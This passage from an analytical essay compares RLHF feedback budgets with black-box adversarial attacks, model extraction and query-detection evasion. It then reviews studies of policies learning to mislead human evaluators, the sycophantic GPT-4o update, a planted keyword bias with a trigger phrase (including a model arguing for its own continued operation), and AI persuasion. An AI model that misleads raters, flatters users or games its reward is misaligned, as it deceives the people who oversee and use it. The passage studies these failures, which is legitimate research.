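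The rest of the saving comes from choosing better queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) observed in *ADBA* that an attacker can find the better of two directions without measuring the exact distance to the boundary along each. The attacker only needs a distance at which one direction fools the classifier and the other doesn't, which takes four queries on average to find. Liu and colleagues added a better starting point, drawn from the image frequencies to which classifiers tend to be sensitive. One version of their attack fooled ResNet-50 on 37% of images within ten queries. On commercial image-labelling services it needed 10 to 20 queries, while *ADBA* needed tens or hundreds.

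### Budgets for language models

Among language models, those that return a decision instead of text are the most similar to image classifiers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, tested twelve attack methods on one such model, with budgets of 64 to 1,024 queries per question. The attacks turned 46.3% of its correct decisions into wrong ones, while resending the unchanged question did so 0.17% of the time. When the researchers reused the altered questions on eight other models without further search, 34% to 52% of the correct decisions changed.

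### Adjustments before comparing

Papers on attacks usually report queries per image or per question, whereas RLHF papers report comparisons for a whole project, so their budgets are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues' per-question budgets are far smaller than 50,000, but across 862 questions and twelve methods they add up to a little over a million queries.

Responses also differ in how much information they carry. In a label-only attack, each response shows only whether the model now gives the picture a wrong label, or the label the attacker chose, so it carries at most one bit, normally without noise. The invented pipeline's 50,000 comparisons carry at most about 18,000 bits, so they provide no more information than about 18,000 noise-free yes-or-no answers could. Confidence scores can carry far more, which is why *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*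 describes attacks that use them as generally stronger. A score printed to six decimal places can carry up to about 20 bits, though an attacker can rarely use them all.

Prior knowledge can replace queries. Cheng and colleagues' attack began with a picture and no knowledge of how the classifier worked. A reward model and a policy both start from pretraining on human writing, much as Park and colleagues' attack starts from a classifier already trained on the same kind of photographs. Developers usually add example answers too, and *GuidedRay* gives a sense of how much examples can help. Within 5,000 queries, its attack succeeded on 40% of ImageNet images with one sample picture of the chosen category and on 77% with 30.

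The size of the allowed change is harder to adjust for, because a pixel limit holds for every picture, while a limit in nats holds on average over outputs. Both can be expressed in nats as ln(1/q), where q is the share of random changes that would work. In an ImageNet test from *GuidedRay*, directions taken from unrelated pictures reached the chosen category 0.52% of the time, and directions taken from a picture of that category 10.1%. These rates correspond to 5.3 and 2.3 nats of selection, so one example picture reduces the selection needed by about 3 nats. The test did not limit the distance moved along each direction, so these figures leave out the difficulty of keeping the change small.

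Finally, the goals differ in difficulty. *GuidedRay* fooled ImageNet classifiers into any wrong label on 94% of images, but into a chosen label on only 40%, even with an allowed change almost seven times as large. RLHF also aims at one verdict, approval, but approval is easier to get than one chosen label out of a thousand. Before any optimization, an output already wins about half of its comparisons with other outputs of the same policy. Training only has to raise an average, so no particular output has to succeed. An attack on a classifier, by contrast, starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and fails unless that picture ends up mislabeled.

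### The invented pipeline against a single image

RLHF's query budget looks small in the simplest comparison. In 2018, a label-only attack used 71,100 queries on one image. RLHF's 50,000 comparisons are about 70% of that, and the 18,000 noise-free answers they are equivalent to are about a quarter.

The budget looks even smaller per prompt. Each of the pipeline's 25,000 prompts received two comparisons, or about 0.7 bits. No attack in the table achieves much with two queries, and Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on about 20% of images with five. An attacker who used 100 queries on each of 25,000 images would need 2.5 million, 50 times the pipeline's total, and would still fail on about a third of the images.

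These figures are not reassuring, because RLHF trains one policy for all prompts instead of working on each prompt separately. In the earlier French example, a dozen comparisons were enough to change every answer. Dividing 50,000 by 25,000 gives the raters' workload per prompt, but it is a poor measure of the pressure on an answer.

### One change for many inputs

A closer match is an attack that finds a single change that works on many pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) computed one faint pattern from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Adding it to new photographs changed the label of 78% to 94% of them, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, a pattern computed from 500 photographs worked on more than 30%.

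The invented pipeline used 25,000 prompts, two and a half times as many inputs as the larger of those experiments. The match is imperfect because the researchers had full access to the classifier and could compute exactly how each value in each picture affected its output. Developers have no such access to a rater, but they do have it to the reward model, so universal patterns correspond better to the stage of RLHF that follows the comparisons. The researchers also found that a pattern computed for one classifier often worked on others. RLHF relies on the same property when it optimizes against a reward model and then shows the results to people.

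### Copying the target from its answers

The stage that does use comparisons resembles model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model to build a copy. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) trained a copy of a commercial service's handwritten-digit classifier, using only the labels it returned for 6,400 queries. They then altered pictures until the copy misclassified them, and the original also misclassified 84% of the altered pictures.

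By raw count, the invented pipeline's budget is nearly eight times as large, but measuring both budgets in bits closes the gap. A label for one of ten digits carries up to 3.3 bits, so 6,400 labels carry up to about 21,000 bits, slightly more than the comparisons' 18,000. Human preferences about text are also far more complicated than the shapes of ten digits. But the digit copy learned nearly everything from its queries, while a reward model starts from a pretrained model.

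How many queries a copy needs also depends on the target's form. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a simple model can give itself away almost at once if it reports exact probabilities. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of the answer are a weighted sum of the input's d features plus a constant:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b

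Each query with a known input and a known p gives one linear equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries recover every weight and the constant.

The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the differences between two outputs' features if the reward is a weighted sum of those features. It has no constant term because equal outputs have even odds. If raters reported exact probabilities, 1,000 comparisons would then recover 1,000 weights. Raters report only choices, so a developer has to estimate each probability by asking several people. With 50 judgments per pair, the estimate is typically off by up to seven percentage points, and 50,000 comparisons would cover 1,000 pairs. The pipeline could therefore get rough estimates of 1,000 weights this way. Fitting all comparisons jointly, with prior knowledge about which features matter, does better.

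The table puts these comparisons side by side.

| What to compare | Invented pipeline | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, against one image in 2018 | 50,000 | 71,100 |
| Noise-free yes-or-no answers, against one image in 2018 | at most 18,000 | 71,100 |
| Queries per input, against a 2026 attack with 66% success | 2 | at most 100 |
| Inputs used to find one change for all | 25,000 prompts | 10,000 photographs |
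| Queries used to copy the target | 50,000 | 6,400 |
| Bits used to copy the target | at most 18,000 | at most 21,000 |

The pipeline's budget looks small next to the first three rows and large next to the fourth and fifth. The last three rows deserve more weight because they concern procedures that learn something general from all their queries. Even in those rows, the pipeline has an advantage only if we ignore noise and the difficulty of the target.

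### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, attacked people through a model of their choices. They collected the choices of hundreds of people playing simple games, and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice from the game so far. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against the network, and had the adversary play against real people.

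In the first game, a player chose between two squares 100 times, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided which square would pay on each trial and tried to steer the player towards one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just give the target more. Players facing the adversary picked the target about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a player with no preference.

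In the second game, players had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols, and players made roughly a quarter more mistakes than with a random order. In the third, a player repeatedly invested money with a trustee, who decided how much to pay back. The adversary played the trustee and learned either to keep more for itself or to make the exchange fairer, depending on the goal the researchers gave it.

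The recorded choices correspond to comparisons, the network to a reward model and the adversary to a policy. Several hundred players making 100 choices each supply tens of thousands of choices, the same order of magnitude as the number of comparisons in the invented pipeline. The adversary also watched each new player's choices and adapted during the game, an advantage that an RLHF policy usually lacks.

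The experiment shows that a copy fitted to this many human choices can be accurate enough to steer people, but not that a policy could move raters by the same amount. The players were learning which square gave rewards and had little reason to suspect a pattern, whereas a rater reads two answers and judges them. Choices between two buttons are also much easier to predict than judgments about a page of text. On the other hand, RLHF can change far more than the timing of 50 rewards.

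### The cost of being caught

All the budgets so far count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for many real targets. When a system that filters malware or harmful content flags a query, the attacker may face slower service or a suspended account. An attacker should therefore count flagged queries separately from the ones that pass.

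The title of "Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" refers to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, using a limited number of eggs. An attacker who wants to locate a filter's boundary to one part in 1,000 can do so in ten queries by repeated halving, but the filter flags about half of them. If the attacker is allowed only one flagged query, the safe method is to start on the permitted side and move one step at a time, which can take up to 1,000 queries. With two flagged queries allowed, 45 queries are enough. Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing label-only attacks make many flagged queries. Their redesigned attacks cut the number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but often needed many more queries in total.

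Some defences also look for suspicious sequences of queries. Liu and colleagues report that one such defence, Blacklight, detected none of their attacks.

Developers face hardly any penalty when raters reject an output. One of the two outputs in a comparison normally loses, so raters reject about half of the outputs they see, but the developer pays the same fee whichever output wins, and the losing output is as useful for training as the winning one. A developer can therefore use the most efficient method to probe the boundary of what raters accept, while someone attacking a content filter may have to use a slower one. This makes the invented pipeline's 50,000 comparisons worth more than 50,000 queries to a filter that could each lead to a suspension.

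Raters can still notice a trick and start marking it down, whereas an image classifier normally doesn't change during an attack. Raters are more likely to notice when a few people do much of the judging, because each of them sees the same pattern many times, but even then the policy loses only the trick they noticed.

Unlike paid raters, users of a deployed product can leave. If a developer trains on their reactions, bad outputs lead to lost customers, complaints and sometimes bad publicity, so the developer's position is closer to that of an attacker whose queries may be flagged. The developer therefore has a reason to test an optimized policy on paid raters first, because their rejections don't have these consequences.

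## Checking the count against studies in which raters were misled

Security researchers count an attack's queries because the number helps predict how often the attack succeeds. Testing whether a count of RLHF's queries is as useful requires studies that record both the query budget and the effect on people's judgment. Four studies come close, but none reports all the relevant quantities: the number of human judgments that reached training, the number of outputs scored in training, the divergence in nats, and the measured effect on people. Some of the missing values can be calculated.

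### Readers and programmers under a time limit

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known correct answers. For question answering, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. They cut each question down to two choices, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the result, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

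The team trained three policies with PPO, and each had its own reward signal:

- For question answering with a task-specific reward, they trained a reward model on 8,525 human judgments of single answers with arguments, which an earlier project had collected without a time limit. People had written some of the arguments, so the number of queries to raters is somewhat below 8,525.
- For question answering with a general reward, they trained a reward model on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.
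- For programming, they used no reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The programming run therefore used no rater queries. The researchers watched how people checked programs and wrote a rule based on what they saw. The rule imitated human evaluators well, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.63 between pairs of evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators and the full set of tests.

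Next, the team hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The team paid more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
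|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The third row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in correctness can't explain its result.

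The readers chose between two answers, so guessing would be wrong half the time. They did only slightly better than that before training, and worse than that after the task-specific run. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes roughly a quarter of an hour. The readers had three minutes, so they had little chance of checking an answer properly and had to lean on the model's argument. After training, those arguments more often contained convincing invented evidence and kept to one line of reasoning. The model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before training, but afterwards some passed all three to five tests.

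Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators got worse, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. A test of the average increase per evaluator gave p = 0.003 for both reading setups, but only p = 0.049 for programming, which had ten evaluators.

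The most useful part of the study for judging a budget is a control run that repeated the training with correctness as the reward. People then judged outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs grew far less than in the original run. Optimizing a policy makes it misleading only if the reward favors something that raters can mistake for quality.

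Two of the four entries are missing because Wen and colleagues report neither the number of passes nor a KL divergence. They list 8,525 training prompts for reading and 2,165 for programming, so a single pass would score that many outputs.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process that combines many reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.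 In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Changing a weight can do this without any more queries to raters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and an agreeable one 0.7, while the users' signal gives them 0 and 1.0. The agreeable answer has the higher total once the weight on the users' signal exceeds 0.3, so raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.4 changes which answer the policy is trained to give.

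OpenAI did not publish the number of ratings, scored outputs or nats, or any measure of how far users' judgment shifted. Little can be inferred about the count except that it was above zero. The earlier estimate of 50,000 ratings a day from a million users doesn't determine the count, because OpenAI didn't say whether it used a day's or a year's worth of ratings.

A second group of judgments belongs on the separate line for evaluations that influence a release. Before launch, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update based on the users' response. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

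This is weaker evidence about misled raters than the experiment with readers and programmers, because nobody has shown that the update led users to believe anything false. But it does show that a change can win users' approval in a trial and then look like a mistake to its developer within days of a full release.

### A bias that travels with better answers

Raters can also steer a policy wrong while judging every pair correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", a little under half of its answers mentioned "AI" repeatedly and were helpful and safe. Most of the others were bad and did not contain the keyword. Raters who preferred good answers would therefore usually prefer answers with the keyword.

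GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on pairs of the best and the worst. The training therefore used 5,120 comparisons by an AI judge and none by people. To check the judge, the researchers also had 20 people pick the best and worst of four answers for 1,000 prompts, but they didn't train on those picks. In 36% of the usable cases, the best answer had the keyword and the worst didn't, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 41% and 0.1%, so human labels would probably have pushed the reward model in the same direction.

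The reward model learned to score the keyword itself highly. In pairs of similar answers, one with "AI" and one without, it scored the "AI" version higher 77% of the time. Under both PPO and DPO, the share of answers with the keyword rose from 19% to about 100%.

Best-of-n selection gives a curve that can be converted to nats. The table shows this curve for a version of the model that had the habit on every prompt, and for a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, that had it mainly on prompts with the trigger.

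| n | Nats | Answers with the keyword, habit on every prompt | Ceiling for that model | Answers with the keyword, Llama with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 65.0% | 70% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 81.6% | 91% | 55.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 93.6% | 99% | 66.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 97.2% | 99.99% | 78.2% |

The ceiling is the share of selected answers that would have the keyword if every answer with it outscored every answer without it. When a share b of all answers has the keyword and selection picks the best of n, the ceiling is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. The measured figures are slightly lower because some answers without the keyword score well. Fewer than two nats were enough to make a habit that appeared in half of the answers nearly universal.

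Hahm and colleagues do not report a divergence for the PPO run, but the ln(1/q) rule for a favoured set gives a minimum. To raise the set's probability from 19% to about 100%, a policy has to move at least ln(1/0.194), or about 1.6 nats, even if nothing else changes. The actual divergence may be much higher.

The keyword spreads only when it is linked with higher quality. When the team made the answers with the keyword slightly better than the others, best-of-16 raised the keyword's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When both kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise, although the selection was just as strong, at 1.84 nats.

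The team also tried four public reward models that preferred the keyword-free answer in most matched pairs. The keyword still spread, because the better answers contained it and the models correctly chose them. Further rounds of comparisons helped only partly. Each of four extra rounds added 2,560 AI-judged comparisons of the optimized policy's answers, bringing the total to 15,360. In the fifth round the keyword spread much more slowly, but the answers also improved much more slowly.

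This limits the argument that fresh feedback repairs whatever a policy exploits. By the fifth round, both answers contained the keyword in 65% of the training pairs, and comparing two such answers does not show whether people want the keyword. Raters can reject a flaw only if they see a comparably good answer without it.

In another test, the researchers took ordinary comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and replaced 5% with pairs in which an answer with the keyword beat one without it. Best-of-n selection then spread the keyword about as much as it had with the original data. If 5% were also enough in the invented pipeline, that would be 2,500 of its 50,000 comparisons. The researchers also got the effect with sexist and militarist propaganda, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Nike, and statements in which the model argued for its own continued operation.

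The researchers built the link between bias and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. They also measured how often a bias appeared in the policy's output, but not whether the answers misled the people who read them.

### A reward model trained to change opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model specifically for persuasion. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Across three experiments, the team tested 19 models on 76,977 people. The conversations averaged nine minutes and about seven replies from the model.

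The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. The persuading model then used best-of-n selection at every turn, writing at least 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sending the one with the highest predicted change.

The training signal is a change in opinion rather than a judgment of the output, but each conversation is similar enough to a rater query to count as one. The number of conversations is close to the invented pipeline's 50,000.

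By the best-of-n formula, selecting from 12 candidates takes up to 1.57 nats and selecting from 20 takes up to 2.05. Divergences add up over replies as they do over tokens, so seven replies take up to about 11 nats with 12 candidates and about 14 with 20. The reward model scores 84 candidates per conversation in the first case and 140 in the second. The 11 nats are close to the invented pipeline's 10, but they are spread over seven replies, whereas the pipeline's policy moved 10 nats on each response.

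Selection increased the change in opinion by 2.32 points on the 100-point scale for two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the models to imitate the most persuasive conversations had no reliable effect (+0.26 points).

The gain was much smaller on models that commercial developers had already trained heavily. Selecting from 12 candidates had no measurable effect (−0.08 points), and selecting from 20 in the next experiment added 0.80 points.

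Selection also made the open models' claims 2.2 percentage points less accurate, but the falsehoods weren't necessarily what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasive conversations contained more checkable claims of every kind. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the study with several universities, suggests that a model that adds more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

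Political opinions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so the experiment measures influence. It counts a person who changed their mind after hearing true facts the same as one who was fooled.

### Budget and effect side by side

The table collects the entries. "Missing" means that the source gives no figure and that nothing it does give allows a useful estimate.

| Case | Human judgments in training | Scored outputs | Nats | Measured effect |
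|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading, task-specific | at most 8,525 | missing | missing | evaluators' errors +15.6 points |
| Wen and colleagues, reading, general | 38,716 | missing | missing | evaluators' errors +7.4 points |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | 0 | missing | missing | evaluators' errors +14.4 points |
| GPT-4o update | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Hahm and colleagues, best-of-16, habit on every prompt | 0 (5,120 by AI) | 16 per prompt | at most 1.84 | keyword 45% → 97% |
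| Hahm and colleagues, PPO | 0 (5,120 by AI) | missing | at least 1.6 | keyword 19% → about 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, open models, 12 candidates | 56,283 | about 84 per conversation | up to 11 per conversation | opinion +2.32 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, developers' models, 12 candidates | 56,283 | about 84 per conversation | up to 11 per conversation | opinion −0.08 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, developers' models, 20 candidates | 56,283 | about 140 per conversation | up to 14 per conversation | opinion +0.80 points |

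The last column mixes errors, keywords and opinions, so ranking all the rows would be meaningless. Rows from the same study can be compared, with care.

More human judgments were not associated with more error. Of the two reading runs, the one with at least 4.5 times as many labels raised errors by about half as much. But the labels also differed in kind, since the smaller set came from people judging arguments for answers to the same sort of question, and the larger from visitors comparing chatbots on anything they liked. A policy may learn more about how readers can go wrong from labels that match the task than from a larger number of general ones. The programming run used no labels, only a good observation about how people check programs, and it raised errors almost as much as the reading run with the smaller set, which had thousands of judgments.

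These differences are also noisy. Each setup's sample included roughly 100 questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a figure such as 65.1% could easily be off by five points in either direction. The rises in accepted wrong answers within each run (24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points) are too large for that error to explain, but the differences between them could be noise.

The count in nats tracks effects better in experiments that varied it. The keyword's share rises steadily with n when the keyword comes with better answers, but without that link, 1.84 nats of selection did not change the share. In the opinion experiments, the same 56,283 conversations and 12 candidates produced an effect of 2.32 points on one set of models and none on another. The researchers suspect that heavily trained models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose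 from. This agrees with the bound σ√(2K), where σ is the spread in the outputs' rewards and K is the number of nats, so a budget in nats alone can't predict the size of an effect.

The task and its format seem to matter at least as much as the optimization. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. Adding an instruction to the prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence increased the shift by 2.29 points. Each of these gains is about as large as the gain from the reward model or larger, and none of them used a reward model.

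The effect of raters' time is harder to isolate. Readers had three minutes, and their accuracy was close to chance before training, which suggests it had little room to fall. But programmers had ten minutes, and their errors rose just as sharply. The two groups faced different tasks under different rewards, and no experiment changed the time limit alone. The persuasion results don't separate the effect of time from that of format either, because a conversation takes longer than a short message but also lets the model answer objections.

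### What a proper test would hold fixed

A clean test would use a task with known correct answers and keep the starting policy, the prompts, the training method, the reward model's size, and the evaluators' pay and instructions the same. It would use a set of 50,000 comparisons and a subset of 5,000, so that both come from the same raters and concern the same kind of output. Developers would train one policy with each set and save it at 1, 3, 10 and 30 nats, which gives eight trained policies plus the starting one. Evaluators who had supplied none of the labels would then judge the outputs. A control trained on correctness, like the one for readers and programmers, would show how much of the change comes from optimization in general.

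To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% in the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, the researchers need about 400 judgments of wrong answers for each policy. They should mix in an equal number of correct answers, or evaluators will learn to reject everything. Nine policies would then require 7,200 judgments, or 360 hours at three minutes each, compared with the 150 hours of human study behind the results for readers and programmers. Training runs also differ by chance, so each would need repeating.

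Having evaluators judge the same nine policies with ten minutes per answer would take another 1,200 hours and would separate the effect of time from that of the budget. If the budget in nats is what misleads people, errors should rise with it at both time limits. If time matters more, the ten-minute evaluators should catch most of the errors even at 30 nats.
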